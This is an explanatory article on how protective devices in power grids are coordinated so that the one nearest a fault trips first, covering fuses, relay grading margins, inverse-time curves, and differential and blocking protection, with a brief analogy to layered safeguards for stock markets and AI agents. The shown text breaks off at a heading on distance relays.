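# Protection coordination and selectivity: how nested safeguards are graded in power grids, stock markets and AI agent systems

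## What is protection coordination, and what goes wrong without it?

In electrical engineering, protection coordination means choosing and setting the protective devices on a power network so that the one nearest a fault disconnects it, and those further back act only if that device fails. A fault is an abnormal condition that a device must disconnect, most often a short circuit. A device trips when it disconnects something automatically. Selectivity, called discrimination in older British usage, means that only the device nearest the fault trips, so the smallest possible part of the network loses its supply. Without coordination, a small fault can black out far more of the network than necessary, or stay connected long enough to start a fire.

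### From the kettle to the street

Electricity for a kettle in a British kitchen passes through a series of protective devices. The kettle's plug holds a 13 A fuse, which *Safety Advice*, from the UK charity Electrical Safety First, describes as a deliberate weak link. Too much current melts the fuse, which breaks the circuit. This protects the lead rather than the kettle. Behind the socket, a fuse or circuit breaker in the household fuse box protects the cable in the wall, which usually feeds other sockets too. Next comes the main fuse, which sits near the meter in a unit that UK Power Networks' *What is a cut-out?* describes as the only equipment inside the home that the network operator is responsible for. Beyond the house are the devices that protect the street, and beyond those is the substation. Engineers call the direction towards the power source upstream and the direction towards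 the kettle downstream.

Suppose the insulation in the kettle's lead fails and two conductors touch. The current jumps from about 13 A to hundreds of amperes or more, and all of it flows through the plug fuse, the breaker in the fuse box and the main fuse. If the plug fuse melts before the other two operate, the household loses only the kettle. If the breaker opens as well, a group of sockets loses power, and if the main fuse melts, the whole house loses power until the network operator sends someone. The damage to the lead is the same in every case, but the size of the outage depends on which devices operate and in what order.

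Protection in homes is not always well coordinated. A faulty appliance sometimes blows the fuse in the fuse box as well as the one in its plug, according to UK Power Networks' *Fuses and circuit breakers*, a page for schools. The reason lies in the difference between an overload and a short circuit. In an overload, a sound circuit carries more current than its cables can stand, for instance because someone has plugged several heaters into one extension lead, and the heat that does the harm builds up slowly. In a short circuit, the current bypasses the appliance and can do harm in a fraction of a second.

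*Co-ordination of electrical devices and auxiliary circuits* (Cronshaw, 2012) explains that the common household circuit breaker has separate mechanisms for overloads and short circuits. A strip of two metals bends as it warms and eventually opens the contacts, while a coil opens them at once when the current reaches a set multiple of the breaker's rating. In a general-purpose ("type B") breaker rated at 20 A, the coil operates somewhere between 60 and 100 A, while at 29 A the strip must open the contacts within an hour or two. When two breakers are in series, the downstream breaker can clear a fault alone as long as the current stays below the level at which the upstream breaker's coil operates. Above that level, Cronshaw writes, both trip instantaneously and selectivity is lost.

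British wiring rules distinguish between total and partial selectivity. According to *Selectivity requirements for distribution circuits*, a trade article in Professional Electrician, selectivity is total if it holds for every current up to the largest that the downstream device can safely interrupt, and partial if it holds only up to some lower value. Two breakers with partial selectivity can therefore be coordinated for an overload but not for a short circuit on the same cable.

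### Relays, breakers and the shape of the network

On the grid, separate devices do the measuring and the switching. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency, and when the reading reaches a set value, called the pickup, the relay either acts or starts a timer. A circuit breaker is the switch that opens when the relay signals it to. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also lists the sensing devices, the communication links and the substation's direct-current supply as parts of the protection system. A failure in any of these can leave a working relay unable to open its breaker.

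Protection has to act quickly. According to *Fundamentals of Protection Practice*, an engineering guide from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the arc at a fault can burn through copper conductors in tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Even well away from the arc, heavy fault current can damage equipment if it lasts more than a few seconds.

How much of the supply a breaker trip interrupts depends on the shape of the network. A radial network branches out from its source, so each customer has only one path to the supply, and opening a breaker cuts off everything downstream. A meshed network has several paths. Phase to Phase, a Dutch firm that makes software for grid operators, notes that transmission grids are usually meshed and have enough reserve to lose one component without interrupting supply, so if the faulty component is removed quickly, the rest keeps running undisturbed.

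In a meshed network, the nearest protective device is harder to identify because fault current can reach the fault from more than one side. The same line can be upstream of one fault and downstream of another. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook Section 8.2 Relay Coordination* describes relays for such networks that check the direction of the current as well as its size.

The device that should clear a fault first provides primary protection, and the one that acts if it fails provides backup protection. According to Schneider Electric, both detect the fault at the same moment, but the backup has a built-in delay that gives the primary device time to clear it. In a radial network, backup protection is almost automatic. ABB's example has one relay on an outgoing feeder and another on the incoming supply, and both start timing when the feeder has a fault. If the feeder's relay or breaker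 fails, the incoming relay trips when its delay ends and cuts off every feeder it supplies, including the healthy ones.

### What protection has to do

Engineers ask four things of protection: sensitivity, speed, selectivity and reliability.

Schneider Electric uses "sensitivity" to refer to the lowest current, voltage or power at which a device operates, so a lower value means a more sensitive device. NERC uses the word comparatively, to mean that the relays intended to operate must respond more strongly than remote relays do to a fault anywhere on the protected line.

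Clearing a fault quickly limits heat and mechanical damage, and also matters to customers far from the fault. ABB notes that a short circuit lowers the voltage around it for as long as it lasts, and that a long dip followed by a surge of load makes the disturbance more likely to spread to healthy parts of the network.

Electropedia's *selectivity of protection* (1995), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines selectivity as the ability to identify the faulty section, whereas NERC defines it as isolating the fault while removing the minimum of equipment from service. A relay can meet the first definition but not the second if it identifies the right section and its breaker then sticks, so that a larger area has to be disconnected. ABB adds that a selective trip shows the repair crew where to look.

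Electropedia defines *reliability of protection* (1995) as the probability that protection performs its required function, which is to operate when required and not to operate when not required. Engineers call the first part dependability and the second security. The table shows both for a single device, whose zone is the part of the network for which it provides primary protection.

| | Fault in the device's own zone | No fault, or a fault in another zone |
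|---|---|---|
| **Device trips** | Correct | Unwanted trip: a failure of security |
| **Device does not trip** | Failure to trip: a failure of dependability | Correct |

The right-hand column includes faults in neighbouring zones as well as normal operation. Coordination matters during those faults because the device carries fault current but still has to stay closed. If the neighbour's own protection fails, a device with backup duty should then trip, so whether a trip is correct depends on when it happens. NERC therefore includes timing in both dependability and security. Operating too slowly is a dependability failure, and operating faster than designed is a security failure.

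Both kinds of error happen in service. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), from the organisation that oversees grid reliability in western North America, counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Only six of the 53 were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC treats these as more severe because the fault stays on the system longer than designed and remote protection has to clear it. Incorrect settings were the leading cause overall, with 17 cases. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study of the wider North American data, likewise found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category.

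On each fault, one or two devices can fail to trip, while many others in the surrounding zones can trip wrongly. Unwanted trips would therefore probably outnumber failures to trip even if a relay were equally prone to both errors, so those counts don't show that relays trip too readily.

### Why the demands conflict

If every device on a radial line tripped the instant it measured fault current, faults would clear as fast as possible. But fault current passes through every device between the source and the fault, so a short circuit at the far end could open all of them and cut power to the whole line when only the last few metres needed to be disconnected.

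The obvious remedy is to make each upstream device wait longer than the one downstream of it, by an interval called the grading margin. The device nearest the fault then trips first, the current stops, and the others reset. According to Electrical Engineering Portal's *The fundamentals of protection relay co-ordination and time/current grading principles*, the main drawback is that the delays add up towards the source, so faults close to the source, where fault currents are highest, take the longest to clear.

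The arithmetic is unkind, because the energy that a fault releases is proportional to the square of the current multiplied by the time it lasts:

energy ∝ I² × t

If a fault near the source draws twice the current of one at the far end and lasts three times as long, it releases 2² × 3 = 12 times the energy. Delay therefore does the most damage where the equipment is under the greatest strain. On high-voltage transmission lines, a long fault may also make the grid unstable by throwing generators out of step with one another. Schneider Electric says that designers normally accept time delays on distribution circuits, but on the highest-voltage systems they use protection that compares measurements at the edges of a zone and needs no delay.

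Sensitivity conflicts with security in a similar way. A low pickup setting detects a faint fault at the end of a long line, but a heavy load on a hot afternoon may reach the same current. NERC requires relay settings that don't trip even during temporary extreme loading, if the system is designed to recover from it.

Duplicating the protection equipment makes missed trips rarer but unwanted trips more common. Schneider Electric calculates that if two independent protection systems each fail with probability x, and either can trip the breaker alone, both fail together with probability x². At x = 0.01, that is one in ten thousand. But if each system also trips wrongly one time in a hundred, the pair does so about two times in a hundred, because a mistake by either system is enough to trip the breaker.

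Requiring both systems to agree makes unwanted trips rare but missed trips twice as common as with a single system. Operators have long chosen this arrangement for busbars, the shared conductors where a substation's lines meet, because losing one can cut supply over a wide area. Adding a third system and requiring any two to agree reduces both error rates to about three in ten thousand, though Schneider Electric calls this arrangement rare. All these figures assume that the systems fail independently.

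### Three meanings of "graded"

People describe several different arrangements as graded or staged protection, and the differences matter as soon as the idea leaves the electrical network.

Grading by location means that the safeguard nearest the fault acts first. The plug fuse, household breaker and main fuse are graded this way. The upstream device covers more, but it acts only if the fault remains after the downstream device has had time to clear it.

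Grading by severity means the response grows as a measured condition gets worse. The main example on the grid is under-frequency load shedding, which disconnects customers in blocks as grid frequency falls through set values. The second block isn't a backup for the first, because the first may have worked perfectly but shed too little load. The fault also isn't assumed to be among the disconnected customers. NERC makes a related distinction between protection, which isolates faults or prevents equipment damage, and control, which may connect or disconnect parts of the network to keep the whole intact.

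Grading by scope means using one safeguard for a single item and another for the whole system, each with its own trigger. For example, stock exchanges pause trading in one stock based on its own price, and halt the entire market based on a fall in an index. The market-wide halt can trigger even when every single-stock pause has worked as intended.

The three can overlap in one piece of equipment. A household breaker is graded by severity because it trips faster for a larger current, and by location because it sits between the plug fuse and the main fuse. In a radial network, scope also follows location, since a device further upstream disconnects more customers. But differences in scope alone do not ensure coordination. If a narrow safeguard and a wide one respond to the same signal, they may trip together unless a delay or some other means determines which should act.

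The same issue arises for AI agents, which are software systems built on language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. A safeguard could act on a single tool call, a task, an agent, a workflow that several agents share, an organisation, or a whole ecosystem of agents belonging to different owners. Grading the triggers across those levels might stop a harmful action at the narrowest level able to contain it, and keep the other safeguards from firing all at once. Power grids have the most developed method for doing this, and stock markets can show what happens when the people being protected can anticipate the trip. How far either carries over to agents depends on whether an agent's error has a location that a safeguard can identify, and on whether the narrow safeguard has time to finish before the wide one must act.

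## How are fuses and relays set so that the nearest one trips first?

On a radial line, every relay between a fault and the source carries roughly the same current, so current alone can't show which relay is nearest the fault. Engineers make the nearest one trip first by adjusting the relays' two main settings, the pickup and the delay before tripping.

The pickup must be above the largest load the line normally carries and below the smallest fault current the relay has to detect. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults* also recommends a pickup of at least 1.05 times the highest current the circuit can carry for a short time, because a typical modern relay that has started timing stops only when the current falls to 95% of the pickup. With a lower pickup, a brief surge could start the relay, and ordinary load could then keep it timing until it tripped. Each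 relay's pickup should also be at least as high as that of the next relay downstream, or a small fault could start the upstream relay but not the downstream one.

### Fixed delays and inverse-time curves

A definite-time relay has the same delay however large the current. In an example from Schneider Electric, four such relays in a row have delays of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 s, increasing towards the source. A fault just beyond the relay furthest from the source draws up to 1,200 A and lasts a little over 0.6 s. A fault just beyond the relay nearest the source draws up to 6,000 A and lasts a little over 1.8 s.

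An inverse-time relay has a delay that shortens as the current rises. Its operating time in seconds is

t = k × β / ((I / pickup)^α − 1)

where I is the measured current, k is a multiplier that the engineer chooses for each relay, and α and β are constants that fix the shape of the curve. ABB lists the constants for four standard curves. The times in the table follow from the formula with k = 1.

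| Curve | α | β | Time at 2 × pickup | Time at 5 × pickup | Time at 10 × pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inverse | 0.02 | 0.14 | 10.0 s | 4.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Very inverse | 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 s | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Extremely inverse | 2 | 80 | 26.7 s | 3.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Long-time inverse | 1 | 120 | 120 s | 30 s | 13.3 s |

Just above the pickup, the denominator is close to zero, so the delay is very long. Raising the current from two to ten times the pickup cuts the delay by 70% on the normal inverse curve and by 97% on the extremely inverse one. The very inverse curve suits lines where fault current falls sharply with distance. The extremely inverse curve suits relays that work alongside fuses, whose melting time also drops steeply as current rises. The long-time curve has more specialised uses. National Grid's (2017) policy for the boundaries between its high-voltage network and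 local distribution networks in Britain specifies it where a resistor connects a transformer to earth, because it matches the way the resistor heats up.

ABB recommends inverse-time relays where fault currents differ considerably between the two ends of a line, or where changes in the network's layout hardly affect fault currents. Definite-time relays are easier to coordinate where the strength of the source varies widely, because their delays don't depend on it.

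Engineers plot each device's behaviour as a time-current curve, with current on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. Durand (2015) notes in the training slides *Overcurrent Protection & Coordination for Industrial Applications* that a fixed limit on I²t, such as the heating a motor can withstand, is a straight line on this chart. One chart can therefore show the curves of every device between the source and a load, along with the largest load, the heating limits of the cables, and the surge a transformer draws when switched on. For the devices to be selective, each downstream curve must lie below the next upstream curve by at least the grading margin at every fault current the two share. If the curves cross, the upstream device trips first at some currents.

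### Adding up the grading margin

The grading margin has to cover the time from the downstream relay's trip signal until the current stops, plus the errors in both relays. ABB works out two examples for modern digital relays.

| Part of the margin | Definite-time relays | Inverse-time relays |
|---|---|---|
| Timing errors in the two relays | 2 × 25 = 50 ms | 260 ms |
| Time for the circuit breaker to open | 50 ms | 50 ms |
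| Retardation time | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Safety margin | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Total | 150 ms | 360 ms |

The 25 ms counts twice because the downstream relay may run late while the upstream one runs early. Retardation time is the last part of a relay's delay, when the relay can no longer cancel its trip even if the current stops. Older relays have a similar problem because the current turns a metal disc, which keeps turning briefly after the current stops. The safety margin, about one cycle of the 50 Hz supply, allows for distortion in the current transformers, which scale the line current down to a level the relay can measure.

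Timing errors take up far more of the inverse-time margin because any error in measuring the current also changes the delay. In ABB's example, the downstream relay should trip after 1,000 ms. Timing tolerance can add about 6% and current measurement error another 2%, so the relay may take 1,080 ms. The upstream relay must still take at least 1,080 ms if its own errors make it trip 14% early, so its nominal time has to be 1,080 / 0.86 ≈ 1,256 ms. That is 256 ms longer than the downstream relay's nominal time, which ABB rounds up to a margin of 260 ms.

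These errors are percentages of the operating time, so they grow with it. Schneider Electric therefore warns that a fixed margin is safe only for large, quickly cleared faults. On a small fault with a long delay, two relays can be within their permitted tolerances and still trip in the wrong order.

Better equipment has shortened the margin. Schneider Electric describes 0.5 s as once normal, 0.4 s as reasonable with faster circuit breakers, and 0.3 s as typical between modern digital relays. Testing also allows a shorter margin because engineers then know more about the relay's errors. For old disc relays, Durand allows 0.4 s if the relay is set by hand and 0.3 s if its actual operating times have also been measured.

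National Grid calculates the margin for each pair of relays but never accepts less than 0.4 s. With two modern relays, its formula gives 16% of the downstream relay's operating time plus 180 ms. This exceeds 0.4 s only if the downstream relay takes more than about 1.4 s, so the minimum applies to most faults. National Grid wrote its first policy on the subject after a study that followed the 2003 power failures found inconsistent and inadequate margins at the boundaries with other companies' networks.

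### Setting three relays on one line

Suppose a radial line has relay A nearest the source, then B, then C. The line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, reduces the fault current with distance from the source. The largest possible fault current is 5,000 A just beyond A, 3,000 A just beyond B and 2,000 A just beyond C. All three relays use the normal inverse curve, and the margin between the trip times of neighbouring relays must be at least 0.36 s.

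The engineer starts at the far end. Relay C has a pickup of 200 A and a k of 0.10, so a 2,000 A fault is ten times its pickup, and C trips after

t = 0.10 × 0.14 / (10^0.02 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.0471 ≈ 0.30 s

For the same fault, B must take at least 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 s. With a pickup of 300 A, the formula gives B a k of 0.182, which the engineer rounds up to 0.185. For A, the critical current is 3,000 A, the largest that A and B both carry when B should trip first. B takes 0.55 s at that current, so A must take at least 0.91 s. With a pickup of 400 A, A needs a k of 0.267, rounded up to 0.27.

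| Relay | Pickup | k | Time at 600 A | Time at 2,000 A | Time at 3,000 A | Time at 5,000 A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 200 A | 0.10 | 0.63 s | 0.30 s | – | – |
| B | 300 A | 0.185 | 1.86 s | 0.67 s | 0.55 s | – |
| A | 400 A | 0.27 | 4.64 s | 1.16 s | 0.92 s | 0.73 s |

A dash means that a fault of that size can only be upstream of the relay, which therefore doesn't carry the current.

When a 2,000 A fault occurs beyond C, all three relays start timing. C trips after 0.30 s, its breaker opens about 0.05 s later, and A and B reset. If C's breaker sticks, B trips after 0.67 s. If B fails as well, A trips after 1.16 s. The fault then lasts almost four times as long as it should have, and everything beyond A loses power.

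On a real line, the margin may be smaller than in the table. During a fault on one feeder, the healthy feeders still draw some load, and ABB notes that the upstream relay measures the sum of that load and the fault current. If another 500 A of load flowed through B but not through C, B would trip after about 0.60 s instead of 0.67 s, and the margin over C would shrink from 0.37 to 0.30 s.

### What each extra level costs

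A 5,000 A fault just beyond relay A lasts at least 0.73 s, although no relay downstream of A carries any of the current. A delays its trip only to give B time to clear faults further away. Heating is proportional to I²t, which is 5,000² × 0.73 ≈ 18 million A²s for this fault and 2,000² × 0.30 = 1.2 million A²s for the fault beyond C. The fault near the source therefore releases about 15 times as much heat at the same resistance.

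The inverse curve reduces this penalty. With definite-time relays at the same 0.36 s spacing, A would take 1.02 s at every current, and the ratio would be about 21. But definite-time relays don't need such wide spacing. With ABB's 150 ms margin, C could trip after 0.30 s, B after 0.45 s and A after 0.60 s, so A would trip sooner than the inverse-time relay does at 5,000 A. The drawback is at low currents, where a 600 A surge from starting motors would trip the definite-time version of A after 0.60 s, but the inverse-time version only after 4.6 s.

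Each additional relay upstream adds at least one more margin to the delay. In Schneider Electric's example of a ring-shaped network, where supply can reach each substation from either side, the six relays in each direction have delays rising from 0.1 s to 2.1 s in steps of 0.4 s.

The delay grows with each level of protection until it reaches the limit of what the equipment can survive. National Grid's 132 kV equipment can carry fault current for 3 s. The backup relay on the transformer supplying that equipment must open the breaker on the lower-voltage side within 2.4 s. If the fault continues, a second stage trips the breaker on the high-voltage side 0.3 s later, and if that breaker fails, other breakers must clear the fault within another 0.3 s, which uses up the full 3 s. With steps of 0.4 s, there is room for at most five more levels below the 2.4 s relay, the lowest tripping after 0.4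 s.

National Grid's policy allows engineers to use the 0.4 s minimum margin between the transformer's relay and the relay that separates sections of a busbar when the calculated margins are too long for all the levels to fit. This makes room for another level by giving up part of the allowance for error.

Engineers can avoid much of this delay with unit protection, the zone comparison already common on the highest-voltage lines, or with blocking signals from downstream relays. A simpler method uses only the current each relay already measures.

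### Grading by current

Relay A can safely trip without a deliberate delay if the current is too large to come from a fault beyond B. ABB sets this instantaneous stage to trip at about 1.2 times the largest fault current at the next relay. *Efficient Extreme Operating Condition Search for Online Relay Setting Calculation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a usual range of 1.2 to 1.3. The factor covers errors in the calculated fault current and in the measuring equipment. ABB adds more margin for relays that respond to the first few cycles of a fault, when the current can be lopsided and briefly register above its steady value.

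In the three-relay example, A's instantaneous stage would have a pickup of 1.2 × 3,000 = 3,600 A. A 5,000 A fault just beyond A would trip it at once, which avoids most of the extra heating. If impedance rises evenly along the line, the fault current falls below 3,600 A about 58% of the way to B. For faults beyond that point, A still takes between 0.84 and 0.92 s to trip.

How much of the line the instantaneous stage covers also depends on the strength of the source. If some generators were out of service and the largest fault current just beyond A dropped to 4,000 A, the stage would cover only the first 21% of the line. ABB therefore always pairs current grading with ordinary time grading, which covers the rest of the line and provides backup.

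Schneider Electric describes an 11 kV network where current grading fails. Two breakers stand at either end of a 200 m cable. When the source is strong, a fault at the far end of the cable draws 8,800 A, so a relay at the near end set to trip at that current would in theory respond to every fault on the cable and none beyond it. But faults just before and just after the second breaker may be only a few metres apart, and their currents differ by about 0.1%, which is too little for the relay to distinguish them. When the source is weak, even a fault right beside the relay draws no more than 6,800 A, so the relay doesn't trip.

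The method does work in the same network where a transformer sits between two relays. The transformer's impedance limits the fault current on its far side to 2,200 A. Schneider Electric allows 20% for relay errors and 10% for changes in the network, and sets the upstream relay's pickup at 1.3 × 2,200 = 2,860 A. A fault on the cable that feeds the transformer draws at least 5,250 A, even from the weaker source. The relay can therefore trip for every fault on that cable and for none beyond the transformer.

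Current grading can also shorten delays further upstream. If B is set to trip instantly above a certain current, A needs a margin over B's slower curve only up to that current. In another of Schneider Electric's examples, the engineer can therefore reduce an upstream relay's k from 0.2 to 0.15 while keeping a 0.4 s margin.

### Grading fuses by energy

Fuses have no settings, so engineers coordinate them by choosing their types and ratings. When a fuse melts, an arc forms across the gap and carries the current until the surrounding powder puts the arc out. Each fuse therefore has two I²t values, one for melting and a larger one for melting and arcing together.

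Two fuses in series carry the same fault current, so the upstream fuse keeps heating while the downstream one is still arcing. Suppose the downstream fuse melts at 1,000 A²s and lets through 2,500 A²s before the current stops. An upstream fuse that melts at 2,000 A²s would also blow, even though its melting threshold is twice as high. According to Schneider Electric's *Industrial and Commercial Power System Protection*, the total I²t of the smaller downstream fuse must not exceed the melting I²t of the larger upstream one.

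Two fuses' curves can look well separated on a time-current chart even though both fuses would blow in a severe short circuit. Mersen's *Selectivity Between 240 480 600V Main And Branch Fuses* (2018), a fuse maker's guide, notes that fuse curves stop at 0.01 s, half a cycle of a 50 Hz supply. A fuse can interrupt a severe short circuit in less time than that, before the current reaches its peak.

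Manufacturers publish minimum ratios between fuse ratings to save engineers the calculation. ELEK's *Protection Coordination Requirements from Standards*, a guide from a software company, quotes a clause from the wiring standard that treats fuses of the same category, rated at 16 A or more, as fully selective at a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Under that rule, a 100 A fuse needs at least a 160 A fuse upstream. Schneider Electric's overcurrent guide reports from tests that grading is generally satisfactory at ratios above two.

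These ratios compound, so in a chain of five fuses, each rated 1.6 times the one below, the fuse nearest the source has about 6.5 times the rating of the smallest. Adding levels of fuses therefore reduces sensitivity, because a bigger fuse responds less readily to small faults.

Schneider Electric advises putting the relay upstream when it is used with a fuse, because a fuse acts so quickly at high currents that a downstream relay could rarely trip first. The relay's pickup current should be about three times the fuse's rating, and the time margin between them should be at least 0.4 s, or 0.15 s plus 40% of the fuse's operating time.

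On some overhead lines, engineers deliberately set an upstream device called a recloser to act before the nearest fuse. A recloser is a breaker that opens for a moment and then closes itself again. Most faults on these lines are temporary, such as a tree branch brushing a conductor, so the fault may have gone by the time the recloser closes, and nobody has to drive out to replace a fuse. The whole line loses power briefly so that the section beyond the fuse doesn't lose it for much longer. If the fault is still there, the recloser stays closed long enough for the fuse to blow. According to *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), the fuse's minimum melting time must be several times the recloser's fast tripping time for this to work.

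### Why the settings go out of date

Relay settings depend on calculated fault currents, which change with the network. A new transformer or generating station can raise them, and losing a line or a generator can lower them. Durand shows two inverse-time relays whose margin falls from 0.2 s at 10,000 A to 0.06 s at 20,000 A. The relays' settings are unchanged, but their curves are closer together at the higher current.

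In the three-relay example, doubling the largest fault current beyond C to 4,000 A would cut the margin between C and B from 0.37 s to 0.26 s, which might still be enough with modern equipment. Grading by current is more sensitive to such increases. If B had an instantaneous stage with a pickup of 2,400 A, a rise of just over 20%, from 2,000 A to 2,401 A, would make B trip immediately for a fault that C should clear.

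To keep the margin from shrinking at high currents, Durand recommends adding a definite-time stage, which stops the delay from falling above a chosen current. He warns that in many modern relays the two stages run independently, and whichever finishes first trips the breaker. With a steep curve, at very high currents, the inverse-time stage can therefore still trip the breaker before the fixed delay ends.

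NERC's *PRC-027-1*, a mandatory standard for the North American grid, gives owners two ways to keep settings up to date. They can repeat the coordination study at least once every six calendar years, or compare fault currents with a recorded baseline and repeat the study if any have changed by 15% or more. Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024), from the regional body that enforces NERC's rules in Texas, applies the six-year limit to the comparison too. A 15% rise uses up most of the margin provided by a 1.2 factor, which also has to cover measurement errors, so grading by current could fail between reviews on a network that changes quickly.

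Li and colleagues describe how engineers normally choose settings that must last for years. The engineers list the operating conditions they expect, including combinations of lines out of service, and find the one that produces the largest fault current at the relevant point. They calculate the setting once, for that worst case, and leave it fixed. They usually omit extreme disasters, because settings that allowed for them would perform worse in ordinary conditions.

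Wind and solar power make relay settings harder to choose. Their output varies, and the electronic inverters that connect many of them to the grid limit the current they supply to a fault. Li and colleagues therefore propose recalculating settings while the network runs, using a neural network trained to predict the worst case. In simulations on two standard test networks, this was faster and more accurate than existing methods. They tested only the instantaneous stage of protection, so the results don't show that a whole chain of relays would stay coordinated.

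Microgrids, which are small networks with their own generation, have a similar problem because current can flow through the same relay in either direction. *Reliability as a Design Principle* (2026) recommends choosing protective devices and their settings at the same time as the generators and the network's layout. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) describes relays that adjust their k values in real time as conditions change.

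An adaptive relay can lose coordination with neighbouring relays when it changes its own settings. If C's delay lengthens and B's stays the same, the margin between them narrows, even if C's new setting is good on its own. National Grid requires a company that changes its protection settings to tell every other company affected. Adaptive relays would need an equally dependable way to stay coordinated with their neighbours.

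## How can a relay act at once and still trip only for its own faults?

A relay in a graded chain waits because the current it measures doesn't show whether a fault is in its own zone or further downstream. Unit protection can trip without waiting because it compares measurements at the edges of a zone and trips only for faults inside it. Other schemes use a signal from a neighbouring relay, the direction of the current, or the ratio of voltage to current to help locate the fault.

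### Comparing current in with current out

The main form of unit protection is the differential relay. Current transformers measure the current at each boundary of a zone, which may be a line, a busbar, a generator or a power transformer. If the zone has no fault, whatever flows in also flows out, and the difference, called the differential current, is close to zero. A fault inside the zone gives the current another path, so the differential current rises sharply. A fault outside the zone raises the current on both sides equally, so the differential current stays close to zero.

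ABB calls this method absolutely selective. The relay needs no grading margin, so it typically trips in less than one supply cycle (20 ms on a 50 Hz grid). It may also respond to a fault current of only a few percent of the rated current, far below an overcurrent relay's pickup.

In practice, the differential current is never quite zero, because the current transformers have small errors that grow with the current. With a fixed threshold high enough to avoid tripping on those errors during a heavy external fault, the relay would miss a weak internal fault. The relay therefore raises its trip threshold as the current through the zone rises.

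Suppose a relay protects a line rated at 1,000 A. It trips when the differential current exceeds 100 A or 20% of the through-current, whichever is larger. It calculates the through-current as the average of the readings at the two ends.

| Situation | Readings at the two ends | Differential current | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 800 A in, 792 A out | 8 A | 159 A | No trip |
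| Fault on the line | 5,000 A in, 3,000 A in | 8,000 A | 800 A | Trip |
| Fault beyond the line | 8,000 A in, 7,840 A out | 160 A | 1,584 A | No trip |
| Fault beyond the line, one current transformer saturated | 8,000 A in, 6,000 A out | 2,000 A | 1,400 A | Unwanted trip |

In the third row, a fixed threshold of 100 A would have caused an unwanted trip. In the last row, even the rising threshold is too low. A current transformer magnetises an iron core, which can hold only a limited amount of magnetism. Fault current is often lopsided for the first few cycles, which pushes the core towards that limit. Once the core saturates, the transformer's output collapses for part of each cycle, although the current in the line hasn't changed. The relay then receives the full reading from one end and too low a reading from the other, as it would if some of the current were escaping through a fault.

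To prevent this, engineers make the threshold rise more steeply above a chosen current. If it rose by 50% of any through-current above 2,000 A, it would be 2,900 A in the last row, and the relay wouldn't trip. For the internal fault, it would be 1,400 A, still far below the differential current. But the steeper slope can also keep the relay from detecting a weak internal fault while a large current passes through the zone.

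ABB describes another remedy for busbars and short lines. All the current transformers are connected together, with a large resistor in series with the relay. A saturated current transformer has a low impedance, so the surplus current from the others flows through it rather than through the relay. Engineers size the resistor for the case where one transformer saturates completely and the others not at all.

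Switching on a power transformer causes a further problem. The surge that magnetises the core enters on one side and doesn't leave on the other, so all of it appears as differential current. Raising the threshold isn't enough, so the relay also checks the current for a strong component at twice the grid frequency, which is typical of the surge, and blocks the trip if it finds one. A separate stage without this block still trips for very large differential currents.

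### The cost of relying on a link

In a substation, ordinary wiring can bring the measurements together. The two ends of a transmission line may be many kilometres apart, so their relays have to exchange measurements over a communication channel, and any error in the timing looks like a difference in current. McDermott, Doty and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection*, a report from a US national laboratory, calculate the effect of an uncorrected delay of 1 ms. On a 60 Hz grid, the current moves through 21.6 degrees of its cycle in that time. Two equal currents 21.6 degrees apart differ by

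2 × sin(21.6° / 2) ≈ 0.375

or about 37% of the current in the line. A perfectly healthy line could therefore exceed the 20% threshold in the example above. Relays compensate for the delay, but in a ring-shaped communication network it may differ between the two directions, and it can change when the network sends signals round a broken link.

If the link fails altogether, the relays cannot compare currents. The *615 series Technical Manual*, for a family of digital relays, describes a supervision function that then blocks differential protection and unblocks overcurrent protection in the same relays.

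### Asking the upstream relay to hold back

Blocking signals need much less communication, because they carry only a yes or a no. Suppose relay B from the three-relay example protects the supply to a busbar, and relay C protects one of the feeders leaving it. B has a fast stage as well as its ordinary inverse-time stage. When a fault occurs on the feeder, both relays detect it, and C sends a signal that blocks B's fast stage. When the fault is on the busbar, C detects nothing and sends no signal, so B's fast stage trips.

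The fast stage still has to wait long enough for a blocking signal to arrive. ABB adds up the shortest safe delay as follows.

| Part of the delay | Typical time |
|---|---|
| C detects the fault and sends the signal | under 40 ms |
| B receives the signal and can still cancel its trip | under 30 ms |
| Safety margin, for instance for saturated current transformers | 1 to 2 cycles (20 to 40 ms at 50 Hz) |
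| Total | about 100 ms |

With time grading alone, B takes 0.67 s to clear a 2,000 A fault on the busbar. With the blocking signal, it takes about 0.1 s, and the delay doesn't grow with the number of levels downstream.

The signal must not block B's slower stage. If C's breaker sticks during a feeder fault, C keeps sending the signal and B's fast stage stays blocked, so only the slower stage can clear the fault.

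C might also send a false blocking signal when B ought to trip, because motors or generators on a feeder may push current back into a busbar fault. ABB's solution is either to set the signalling stage above the largest current the feeder can supply in reverse, or to use a relay that checks direction.

### Direction in a ring

Directional relays trip only for faults in front of them, so engineers can grade the clockwise and anticlockwise relays in a ring as two separate chains. A relay that ignored direction would respond the same way to a fault on the line in front of it and one on the busbar behind it, although the two faults need different delays.

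Alternating current reverses many times a second, so a relay determines the direction of a fault from the timing of the current relative to the voltage. The usual method compares the current in one phase with the voltage between the other two, because a nearby short circuit may leave almost no voltage on the faulty phase. If all three phases are short-circuited close to the relay, it uses the voltage it recorded before the fault. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook Section 8.8 Protection of Meshed Networks* notes that this record is valid only for a limited time, since the grid's frequency may drift.

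Directional relays make time grading possible in a ring but don't shorten the delays. Schneider Electric's ring, for example, has a 2.1 s delay even though its relays check direction.

### Distance relays and their zones

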